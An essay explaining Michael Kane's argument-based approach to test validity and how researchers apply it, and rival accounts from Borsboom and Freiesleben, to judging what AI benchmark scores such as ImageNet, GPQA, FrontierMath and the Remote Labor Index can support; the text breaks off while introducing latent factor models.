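# Kane's argument-based approach to validity and the evaluation of AI systems

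## What Kane's framework requires

Michael Kane's argument-based approach to validation is a method for judging whether test scores can support the conclusions and decisions people base on them. Kane, a theorist of educational testing, developed it between 1990 and 2013, and researchers who evaluate AI systems have since adopted it. His central idea is that a tester can validate a particular interpretation or use of the scores, but not the test itself.

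Suppose a college gives a new student an algebra test, and she scores 60 out of 100. The score may be good evidence that she can solve about 60 percent of similar problems. It may be poor evidence that she will struggle in calculus, because the calculus instructor may teach the necessary algebra along the way. On its own, it is hardly any evidence that a term of remedial algebra would help her. So we can't say whether the test is valid until someone states what they want to conclude from the score. Validity here means the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation or use of a score.

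### From kinds of validity to a procedure

Early test theorists mostly asked whether a test served its purpose, which often meant whether its scores predicted a later outcome (the "criterion"), such as first-year grades. For achievement tests, they could also ask whether the questions covered the subject. Neither question works well for anxiety or intelligence, which have no syllabus and no agreed criterion. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for such cases in 1955. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, and they proposed to support claims about a construct by testing the predictions of a theory that includes it.

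That left testers with several kinds of validity, and they were tempted to pick whichever was easiest to show. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, spent much of his career arguing against this. By 1989 he had combined the kinds into a single judgment about what scores mean and whether they justify the actions people base on them. He included the social consequences of testing, intended or not, in that judgment.

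Messick's account was hard for testers to apply because it treated every sort of evidence as relevant, so they couldn't tell where to begin or when to stop. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, looked for guidance in the 1985 edition of the US testing profession's *Standards*. Of its 25 standards on validity, 16 dealt with evidence about a criterion, three with constructs and two with content. A tester could learn from them how to run a study, but not which studies a given test needed. Kane expected that testers would therefore collect whatever evidence came easily and have no way to tell how much progress they had made.

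Kane turned the complaint into a procedure, which he reworked in a 1992 article, a 2006 handbook chapter and the 73-page *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013).

### Two arguments

The procedure has two parts. Whoever relies on the scores first writes out an interpretation/use argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a test performance to the claims and decisions based on it. Kane called this the "interpretive argument" in his earlier work. The second part is the validity argument, a critical appraisal of whether that chain is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible.

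Kane likened validation to Karl Popper's picture of science, in which a researcher proposes a conjecture and then tries to refute it. While the test is being built, its developers state the argument, look for gaps and adjust either the test or the claim. Once the argument is reasonably mature, they identify its most doubtful assumptions and collect data that could prove them wrong. Evidence for something everybody already believes adds little. For example, hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires some algebra, so a study confirming it would be wasted effort, but the choice of a passing score deserves close scrutiny.

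Checking an assumption relies on further assumptions, so the checking could go on forever. Kane lets a tester stop when the remaining assumptions look unproblematic, though a new challenge can reopen the question. Scientists do the same. A psychologist who times reactions with an electronic clock, for example, takes the physics of the clock for granted unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

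Kane's approach draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* to describe the parts of a single step in an argument. In Toulmin's scheme, data support a claim through a warrant, the general rule that licenses the inference. Backing is the evidence for that rule. A qualifier such as "probably" shows how firmly the claim follows, and a rebuttal names circumstances in which the rule would not apply. For example, a student might score 42 on the algebra test when the cutoff is 50. The score is the datum, and the claim is that she is probably not ready for calculus. The warrant is that students who score below 50 lack algebra that the course uses, and the backing might be records of how earlier students with such scores did in the course. A rebuttal would be that she was ill on the day of the test. Stating the warrant separately is useful because the problem usually lies in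 the warrant rather than the data.

### The chain for a placement test

In Kane's own example, students who score at or above a cutoff on an algebra test go into calculus, and the rest take a remedial course first. This is one of the simplest uses of a test, but he still warned that laying out the whole argument "can get quite complicated".

Authors divide the chain of inferences slightly differently. Kane's 1990 report has no separate step for scoring, while Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, lists scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules, but no separate step for theory. Combining the lists gives five inferences.

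**Scoring** turns a set of written answers into a number. The assumption is that the scoring rule is appropriate and that graders apply it accurately and consistently. Mathematicians can check the answer key, and two graders can mark the same scripts independently to see whether they agree. This step can fail through ordinary mistakes, such as an error in the key or a computer rejecting "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

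**Generalization.** When the college reports that John got a 60, it leaves out that he got it on May 6, in auditorium B, from a script that Professor Jones marked. The college is treating those details as irrelevant. It assumes that another set of similar questions, another day or another marker would have given nearly the same result. Here testers have well-developed statistics. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\rho$ their reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between students), then the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the chance error in one student's score, is

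$$\text{SEM}=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $\sigma=10$ and $\rho=0.84$, the standard error is 4 points. A student who scores 48 against a cutoff of 50 is half a standard error short, and on another day could easily have been placed in calculus. The usual failure is too few questions, or questions that sample the domain badly. A subtler failure is a reliability figure that omits some sources of error. If the tester calculated it by comparing two halves of a test taken on one morning, it doesn't measure how much scores vary from day to day.

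**Extrapolation.** The college cares about how students use algebra within calculus problems, where nobody labels it as algebra and there are no options to choose from. The test, however, may consist of separate multiple-choice questions in a single sitting, so the college has to assume that the two kinds of performance are closely related. Kane suggested going through the calculus course and recording which algebraic techniques students actually use, to replace a vague appeal to "algebra" with a claim about particular skills. Comparing scores with later work in the course would also help. The inference fails if students can pass in a way the course does not allow, such as substituting each of the four options into the equation until one fits. A longer test of the same kind would shrink the standard error but would not fix this problem. Kane added that there is no sharp line between generalization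 and extrapolation, since testers rarely draw a truly random sample from the tasks they care about.

A **theory-based inference** goes beyond describing a student's performance and explains it by a trait nobody can see, as when the college tells a student that he failed because he lacks skill in algebra. This assumes that the theory behind the explanation is sound and that the trait, rather than something else, produced the score. Evidence might come from a model of how students solve such problems or from the design of the questions. For example, a problem has to be new to the student to show understanding instead of recall. Kane quoted Cronbach's caution that answering any item takes dozens of mental processes, starting with hearing the instructions. A tester may name one of them as the thing measured only if every student can and will carry out all the others. A wordy algebra test fails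 this condition because a weak reader who knows the algebra gets a low score.

How much theory a test needs is not fully settled. Kane held in 1990 that essentially all interpretations contain some theory-based inference, at least implicitly. He also insisted that an interpretation need not rest on a formal theory and is not inferior without one.

The last step, the **decision**, goes from "not ready" to "take the remedial course". It assumes that the cutoff is in the right place, that the remedial course teaches the missing skills and improves a student's chances in calculus afterwards, and that students who passed the test would gain little from the course. As Kane pointed out, the college has also judged that preventing failures in calculus justifies a second course, and that sorting students is better than redesigning calculus so that everyone can keep up. These are value judgments, which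 a correlation cannot settle.

Colleges are most likely to go wrong in deciding what the evidence has to show. Shepard's 1993 chapter, *Evaluating Test Validity*, argued that a college using a placement test needs evidence that low scorers do better with the extra course than without it, and that showing that scores predict calculus grades is not enough. Suppose 80 percent of students who score around 70 pass calculus, but only 30 percent of those who score around 40 do. The test predicts very well. But if the low scorers still pass at 30 percent after a term of remedial algebra, the course has taken up their time without improving their chances. To find out whether the course helps, the college would have to compare similar students who did and did not take it, because a table of scores against grades does not include that comparison.

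### What follows from the chain

Kane summed up the approach in 2013 in eight points. In plain words:

1. What people validate is a proposed interpretation or use of scores, never the test or the scores themselves.
2. How valid it is depends on how well the evidence supports the claims.
3. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones.
4. Ambitious claims, such as claims about constructs, tend to be more useful, and they are harder to validate.
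5. Interpretations and uses change over time, and the evidence they need changes with them.
6. Judging a use means judging its consequences, and bad consequences can make a use unacceptable.
7. Rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation beneath it.
8. Validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it.

Another of Kane's examples, a test made of passages with questions about them, shows why more ambitious interpretations need more evidence. The same scores can be interpreted as skill at answering questions about passages, as reading comprehension, as a sign of verbal aptitude, or as a sign of general intelligence. Each interpretation requires assumptions that the previous one did not, so evidence that amply supports the first may provide almost no support for the last. The modest claim is safer and, as Kane conceded, perhaps less interesting. A tester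 whose evidence doesn't support a stronger claim can always retreat to the modest one, which is respectable provided that everyone who relies on the scores does the same.

Kane also wrote that the argument is no stronger than its weakest links. Excellent evidence for one inference cannot make up for a bad inference elsewhere. For example, a test reliability of 0.95 does not justify placing students in a remedial course that fails to teach them. A failed inference undermines the claims that depend on it but can leave earlier claims intact. If the algebra test is largely a reading test, that undermines the claim about skill in algebra, along with the claim about readiness for calculus and the placement decision, which both depend on it. If instead the calculus instructor teaches the algebra as it comes up, the test is a poor guide to readiness and the college should stop using it for placement,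 but the scores are still good evidence of skill in algebra.

### Two objections from educational testing

Gregory Cizek, a measurement specialist at the University of North Carolina, thinks the whole tradition since Messick confuses two questions. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), he argues that the word "validity" covers both what scores mean and how they should be used, which call for different evidence. For a high-school biology test, the first question is whether scores reflect mastery of the biology curriculum, and the second is whether a state should use them to award diplomas. Experts can help answer the first by confirming that the test questions match the curriculum, but this gives no reason to tie diplomas to the test. Finding that the diploma rule keeps more pupils in school, or drives them out, doesn't help determine whether the test measures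 biology. Cizek concludes that nobody can merge the two bodies of evidence into one verdict, and he observes that nobody ever has. He would keep "validity" for the meaning of scores and assess their use with the methods of program evaluation, such as cost-benefit analysis and consultation with the people affected.

Cizek is right that interpreting a score and using it require different evidence, as the placement example shows. But this may not count against Kane, whose framework already separates the two judgments. Under that framework, an interpretation can be valid even when a proposed use of the score is not justified. Each inference has its own assumptions and evidence, and the procedure does not require evaluators to average them into a single number. Cizek also accepts that any defensible use depends on sound score meaning, which is close to Kane's own ordering, where interpretation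 comes before use.

The remaining dispute is largely about a word. In *The great validity debate*, Newton and Baird (2016) introduced a journal issue with contributions from Kane, Cizek and others, and reported that no contributor denied that testers must eventually evaluate use as well as meaning. They disagreed over whether "validity" should name both. Denny Borsboom and his colleagues would narrow the term further, to whether the attribute exists and causes the scores. Cizek regards the dispute as one of logic. Shepard (2016) returned to the subject in *Evaluating test validity* to defend the broad definition in the current *Standards*, which joins interpretation and use, and she did not accept that a simpler definition is better because it is simple. One practical reason to side with her and Kane is that people outside the profession take "validated" to mean "fit for the purpose". Under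 a narrower definition, a college that had checked only the meaning of its algebra scores could truthfully call the test validated even if its placement policy helped no one.

The other objection is that the approach is easier to describe than to carry out. Brennan praised it as a "simply-stated two-step enterprise" of specifying the claims and then evaluating them, and thought it by far the best current basis for optimism about better validation. Practice has been slower to improve. One contributor to Newton and Baird's special issue pointed out that validation is often inadequate and that some testing programs skip it altogether.

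Part of the difficulty is the amount of detail. In the talk *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), a specialist at the Center for Assessment, an American organization, credits Kane with a practical way to plan studies but warns that a full network of claims, warrants, backing and qualifiers can overwhelm people so much that they do no studies. The speaker says nobody has to work in that much detail. A tester can list what the test is supposed to do and look for evidence for and against each item. That seems fair and close to Kane's own practice. He only ever sketched the argument for his placement test, and he warned readers not to treat his steps as a checklist.

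The talk also complains that theorists offer little guidance on weighing the evidence once it is in, and a lighter format does not help with that. Studies arrive over years, some favorable and some not, while the test stays in use. The testing company Cognia publishes a "validity scorecard" that sets out the evidence for each claim so that outsiders can debate its overall strength. Kane offers no formula either. In his account, the tester decides at some point that the argument is good enough for now, but Kane does not say how good that is or who gets to decide.

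## Arguing from benchmark scores to claims about AI

AI developers use benchmarks much as colleges use placement tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer runs a model on the tasks, reports the score and uses it to tell people what the model can do. Machine learning has good mathematics for one step of this argument, generalizing from the benchmark's items to more items of the same kind. It has nothing comparable for the later steps, which the claims people care about usually depend on. This gap is the main reason some AI researchers have turned to Kane.

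### An early application to a reading test

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, proposed applying Kane's approach to tests of whether AI systems understand language, which researchers in that field had not yet done. They objected to exaggeration in both directions, with some researchers announcing that a model understood text as well as people do and others treating its failure in particular situations as proof of a general inability. In their view, a test can only provide evidence that a model understands well enough for a stated purpose on a stated kind of task, and cannot define understanding itself.

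Sugawara and Tsugita also worried about what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many small choices that let researchers reach the result they want. Good checks for language benchmarks already existed, but researchers could run the convenient ones and skip the rest. So Sugawara and Tsugita took six inferences from Chapelle and colleagues, who had extended Kane's list for language tests, and attached 16 questions to them. The questions include whether experts have reviewed the items and whether the design guards against shortcuts to the answers.

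Their worked example was SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Its developers had analyzed the reasoning required by only 100 questions, and their categories left out reasoning about time and causes. The scoring rule counted the words a model's answer shared with the reference answer, which gives one overall number that doesn't show which skills are weak. When other researchers collected similar questions about newspaper articles and product reviews, average scores fell sharply. Another team inserted a distracting sentence into the passages, and the models began to answer wrongly.

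Others had already found several of these faults. Sugawara and Tsugita added an account of which step each fault damages. A model that a stray sentence can mislead may still answer ordinary SQuAD questions, so the score still fairly measures that skill, but the claim that the model comprehends what it reads is in doubt. Sugawara and Tsugita admit that a single test set probably can't satisfy all 16 questions. The questions are also about the test set, so a developer could work through them without ever writing down a claim about the model.

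### What the mathematics covers

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025, revised August 2026), Freiesleben and Zezulka start from the claim that a benchmark score is meant to support. They point out that benchmarks became standard in the late 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA wanted to get away from grand claims about machine intelligence. It had researchers compete on narrow problems with shared data and a hidden test set. Researchers now use such scores to make claims about general abilities again.

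They write every argument from a benchmark in the form

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I.$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the conclusion, and $A$ for the further assumptions needed for $I$ to follow. Writing the argument as a deduction, with an arrow, moves the uncertainty into $A$ but doesn't remove it. Suppose a conclusion rests on eight independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely. The chance that all eight hold is $0.9^8$, or about 43 percent, even though each looks safe on its own. Freiesleben and Zezulka look for sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, so the conclusion might still be true if an assumption fails, and 43 percent is only a lower bound on its probability.

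In this four-step procedure, an evaluator states the conclusion precisely, lists conditions under which it would follow, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The evaluator then repeats the steps with the narrower conclusion. The first two steps produce Kane's interpretation/use argument, and the rest make up his validity argument.

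The well-understood step is generalization. Suppose a model $f$ labels images. For each image $x_i$ in the evaluation set $D_e$, with correct label $y_i$, a metric $\ell$ gives the size of the error, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The empirical error is the average over the evaluation set:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The expected error is the average over the whole population that the images came from, which nobody can observe:

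$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the model is independent of the evaluation data, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The law of large numbers then guarantees that the empirical error converges to the expected error as the evaluation set grows. The inference may still hold if evaluators relax these conditions, but it can require more data. For instance, if researchers have tuned their models to earlier results on the same test data, reaching the same precision can take a much larger evaluation set.

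Neither paper divides the rest of the chain quite as Kane does. The table matches the papers' labels to the terms used here and gives the conditions Freiesleben and Zezulka set.

| Term used here | Sugawara and Tsugita | Freiesleben and Zezulka | Their conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate step | Domain definition | None | |
| Scoring | Evaluation | None | |
| Generalization | Generalization | Generalization | Independent model, random sample, enough items |
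| Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Scores hold up on related problems and data, and are informative about other metrics |
| Extrapolation | None | Conceptualization | Benchmark captures the task, data represent its classes, metric reflects success |
| Theory-based inference | Explanation | Theorization (outside their main five) | A plausible theory of the construct, and items that represent what it predicts |
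| No separate step | None | Predictability | Diverse models, enough data, relevant features measured |
| Decision | Utilization | Decision | Rule serves its goal, treats groups fairly, has no harmful side effects |

Conceptualization is the step from a set of benchmarks to a task in the ordinary sense, such as classifying images. Kane treats it as part of extrapolation. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate the two because extrapolation is about performance on other benchmarks, while conceptualization is about performance on the task itself. Their account has no scoring step, so doubts about the answer key or the metric fall under conceptualization.

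### What the ImageNet scores supported

The ImageNet Challenge asked models to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, and computer vision researchers treated this as progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what assumptions this inference requires.

With roughly 100 evaluation images per class, chance error was small. Independence was more doubtful, because researchers had spent years using results on the same images to adjust their methods. Recht and colleagues tested this in 2019 by building a new evaluation set with the original collection procedure. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, though their ranking held. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, whereas a drop caused by years of tuning to the old images should have been at least as large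 for them as for older models. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed it to subtle differences between the two sets of images.

That explanation supports generalization but weakens extrapolation. If unintended differences can reduce a model's accuracy that much, then 3.57 percent is not its error rate on photographs in general. Other datasets showed the same pattern of large drops and stable rankings. For example, when Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks, the models ranked in almost the same order.

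The labels caused a further problem, because ImageNet gives each image one correct label, but Shankar and colleagues estimated that about 20 percent of the images have several plausible ones. A photograph of a dog on a street might reasonably be labelled as a dog, a mailbox or a street sign. The challenge compensated by letting a model make five guesses and counting it as correct if any matched the official label. A model could therefore get full marks for the right breed of dog plus four absurd guesses, and fail with five sensible guesses that omitted the official label.

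This narrows the claim from accuracy to ranking. Suppose model A labels 76 percent of the original images correctly and model B 70 percent, and on fresh images they manage 64 and 57 percent. A prediction that A would label 76 percent of new photographs correctly would be wrong by 12 points, but A would still be better than B. The ranking can hold when scores fall, as long as they fall together. It covers only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them, which narrowed when experts allowed several labels per image. A ranking is enough for a researcher deciding which method to build on, which was ImageNet's main use, but it doesn't show a buyer whether a classifier is accurate enough for a particular job.

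OpenAI ran a similar check in 2026. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have met those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39 percent, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent, but their order again stayed the same. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that prior exposure inflated the old scores.

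Some claims depend on the absolute level of the scores rather than the ranking of the models. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds from survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Concluding from these scores that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable requires ruling out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information. The survey had 12,942 variables for those few thousand families, and later interviews revealed influences it had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka claim only that predictions from the data usually available will be poor. The top model for grades changed in more than half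 of the resampled test sets, but this hardly affects their claim, which is about how badly all the models did.

Machine learning researchers had found nearly all of this evidence without using Kane's framework. Its proponents' best argument is that it organizes the evidence. Reused test data, shifts between datasets and ambiguous labels had been separate complaints about benchmarks, and it was unclear what to conclude from them together. Once each complaint is attached to an inference, an evaluator can see which claims it defeats and which claims the flawed benchmark can still support.

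### Sorting the evidence by type

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also begin with the claim, but they don't lay out a chain of inferences. They ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions, or about a construct such as reasoning. The answer determines which of five forms of validity need the most attention:

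- **Content validity:** whether the test covers the relevant material.
- **Criterion validity:** whether scores agree with an accepted standard or predict a later outcome.
- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the intended construct and not something else.
- **External validity:** whether the result holds in other settings.
- **Consequential validity:** whether interpreting and using the scores has acceptable effects.

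Salaudeen and colleagues draw mainly on Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 against Messick's merging of every kind of validity into construct validity. On this view, if Math Olympiad scores reliably predict scores on college algebra questions, people can use them for that prediction even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is. A claim about mathematical reasoning itself needs much more support, ideally a theory that relates such reasoning to other abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI research mostly lacks such theories.

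Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use GPQA as their main example. It is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief based on their paper, considers three claims that people might make about a model with a high score. The first, that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, is mostly supported. The second, that it can answer specialized scientific questions in general, needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering and from questions without answer options. The third, that it has general graduate-level reasoning, is largely unsupported, since GPQA doesn't test reasoning outside science or separate reasoning from recall. In Kane's terms, the first claim needs little more than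 generalization, the second needs extrapolation, and the third needs a theory-based inference.

GPQA scores have since reached their ceiling. On the 198 hardest questions, known as GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. LLM Reference, a site that tracks results, lists an October 2026 run of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4 percent. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error at this level is about 1.3 points, so the difference between the two scores is not meaningful. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because performance has saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. The modest claim is now about as secure as this test can make it. The higher scores add little support for the claim about reasoning, because more correct answers to the same questions don't show how models perform on other kinds of problem.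 That claim may well be true of current models, but supporting it requires other evidence.

The five forms are easier for a policymaker to use than a full chain, and on GPQA they lead to much the same conclusion. However, they show less clearly how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and their two documents differ on GPQA's external validity. They wrote in the paper that its generalizability remained unverified without a comparison to other multiple-choice science tests, but in the brief that it had been shown to generalize to other graduate-level assessments. Anyone writing out the inference from GPQA to those other assessments would have to name the study that supports it.

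### Hard mathematics and paid work

Two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much can depend on extrapolation. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 20.8 percent for the same model on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 to measure how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional.

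The FrontierMath score is strong evidence that Astra can solve extremely difficult problems whose answers mathematicians already know. According to systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site, the revised tier has 43 problems, and the main scores exclude the two public ones. A score of 97.6 percent therefore means Astra solved 40 of 41. With so few problems, a 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from about 87 percent to nearly 100.

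FrontierMath's independence from OpenAI also needs checking, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 percent of the others. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, so this result is mildly reassuring, though it covers an earlier model and an earlier set of problems.

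Using scores on solved problems to predict performance on open ones is an extrapolation, even within mathematics. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each AI a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. Astra settled two of them, or 3 percent. Doing so at that price is remarkable, but nobody could have predicted the rate from a score of 97.6 percent on Tier 4.

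When OpenAI released Astra, it also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. These proofs are direct evidence that Astra can contribute to research mathematics, so that claim doesn't have to rest on extrapolation from a benchmark. But they don't show how often Astra would succeed on an open problem chosen in advance, which is what the Erdős benchmark measures.

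Astra's score of 20.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index supports the claim that it can complete about a fifth of freelance projects like those in the index to a professional standard. This is compatible with its 97.6 percent on the Tier 4 mathematics problems, because a freelance project may require a model to interpret a client's brief, handle many files and deliver something the client would accept, and Tier 4 tests little of that. It would be a mistake to infer from the mathematics score that Astra can do most skilled work, or from the Remote Labor Index score that it is poor at mathematics.

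A ranking of models might carry over from mathematics to paid work even though the percentages don't, as happened with ImageNet. The two companies' tables have only two models in common. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on both tests, by 97.6 to 87.8 percent in mathematics and by 20.8 to 17.9 percent on freelance projects. To establish a pattern, an evaluator would need scores for many more models on both tests. The evaluator would also need to update the evidence regularly. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects when the index appeared in October 2025, and by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

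## Whether a theory of the capability must come first

Scores on mathematics problems and freelance projects support claims about tasks, which can be listed. A claim that a model can reason is harder to specify because people disagree about what reasoning includes. In Kane's framework, such a claim relies on a theory-based inference, but whoever makes the claim has to supply the theory. On two rival accounts, validation should begin with that theory. One defines the capability by its relations to other capabilities, and the other makes validity depend on whether the capability exists and causes the scores.

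### Defining reasoning before testing it

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should build a nomological network before they build a benchmark. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a theory that defines a construct by its expected relations to other constructs and to observable measures. Freiesleben used Kane's approach in the analysis of ImageNet he wrote with Zezulka, but he objects that Kane concentrates on what follows from a score and gives little help in working out what the score measures. This hardly matters for a narrow task such as forecasting the weather, but it matters for reasoning, because people who hear that a model reasons well will assume it also has the abilities that accompany good reasoning in a person.

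His example comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, $g$, which psychologists use to explain why people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others.

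A researcher who adopted this theory would first write down which tasks make up reasoning, how much weight each gets, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researcher would then build a benchmark for each task. A sequence test might ask what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and the researcher would have to justify the choice of items and check that a second, independently built sequence test gives similar results. The reasoning score would be the weighted average of the task scores. Finally, the researcher would test many models and compare the correlations with the theory. If reasoning scores correlated at 0.7 with working memory and 0.05 with emotional intelligence, the results would fit the theory. If the two figures were reversed, either the benchmarks or the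 theory would be wrong, and the researcher couldn't tell which from the correlations alone.

Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have only begun to validate them properly. That is sensible for now, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark could protect any theory from refutation.

Writing the network first guards against two faults. Construct underrepresentation means that a test omits part of what it is supposed to measure. For example, a test of coding ability that only asks models to complete functions leaves out debugging and code review. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something the test is not supposed to measure affects the scores. For example, a model that tends to pick option A gains marks on a multiple-choice test whenever A is correct. Both examples come from *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo,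 2025).

Such faults are common. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. The review supports Freiesleben's diagnosis, but it can't show that his remedy works. That would require comparing benchmarks built from a network with benchmarks built without one.

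### Asking whether the attribute exists

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity much more simply. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A thermometer qualifies because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury, whether or not the readings also correlate with ice cream sales. Borsboom and his co-authors therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes. Correlations between attributes are the main evidence in a nomological network.

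Borsboom's complaint about Kane appears in Borsboom (2009), in *Educational Measurement (4th ed.)*, a review of the handbook that contains Kane's 2006 chapter. He invents a test score:

$$\frac{\text{birth year}\times\text{height}}{\sqrt{\text{postal code}}}.$$

Someone born in 1990 who is 1.8 meters tall and lives in postal code 10001 would score about 36. People could find uses for this number, and Borsboom was certain that Kane's approach could support any inference they drew from it. Yet nobody would call it a measurement of an attribute. He concluded that a framework that covers every interpretation of every score is not specifically about measurement.

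He is right about the scope of Kane's framework, but not every interpretation would pass under it. The claim that high scorers tend to live in areas with low postal codes would pass, because it is true and easy to check. The claim that high scorers are more intelligent would fail for lack of evidence, and so would the claim that the score measures some hidden attribute. Kane intends to allow modest uses of a score even when it doesn't measure any particular attribute.

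Borsboom also wanted testers to distinguish measures from composites. A cost-of-living index, for example, adds up rent, food and transport, but no single thing called the cost of living causes all three prices. This distinction is awkward for Freiesleben, whose reasoning score is a weighted average of task scores. Averaging the scores doesn't show that one ability causes them.

Freiesleben argues that the causal account asks for too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but he does not think they have found one for reasoning. He would still allow talk of capabilities in the meantime, because it helps people predict what models will do. Borsboom doubts that relations to other terms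 can pin down the meaning of many psychological terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, while AI researchers can easily run one model on many benchmarks and so build a much denser network of relations. That would help with meaning, but the network would still consist only of correlations.

### Where the accounts conflict

The conflict with Kane is smaller than it looks because, as Freiesleben acknowledges, Kane also held that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. In Kane's terms, the network is backing for the warrant of a theory-based inference, and evidence of a causal mechanism can also be backing. Some authors therefore treat the three accounts as complementary, and Freiesleben expects his own account to need Kane's once attention shifts to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

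The Stanford textbook is one such mixture, taking its definition of validity from Borsboom and most of its method from the traditions he criticized. In the June 2026 edition, Truong and Koyejo adopt Borsboom's definition, which makes existence and causation the standard for validity. But they also place the construct in a nomological network and gather the same five kinds of evidence as Salaudeen and colleagues, whose paper Koyejo co-wrote, because different causal structures can produce the same pattern of scores and the data alone can't show which one is real. In the 2025 edition, they were further from Borsboom and called validity "a property of the inference, not the instrument", which could have come from Kane.

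Three disagreements remain: whether useful predictions need a defined construct, whether theories about humans transfer to models, and whether model capabilities are real attributes. Evidence can bear on each of them.

### Prediction without a definition

One way to test whether prediction needs a defined construct is to let a statistical method find the capabilities and see how well they predict. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used scores for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models until March 2025. The scores covered 19 subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from evaluating logical expressions to detecting sarcasm.

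Kearns compared three methods. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain the scores $\mathbf{b}_j$ of model $j$ by a few capabilities $\mathbf{f}_j$:

$$\mathbf{b}_j=L\mathbf{f}_j+\mathbf{e}_j.$$

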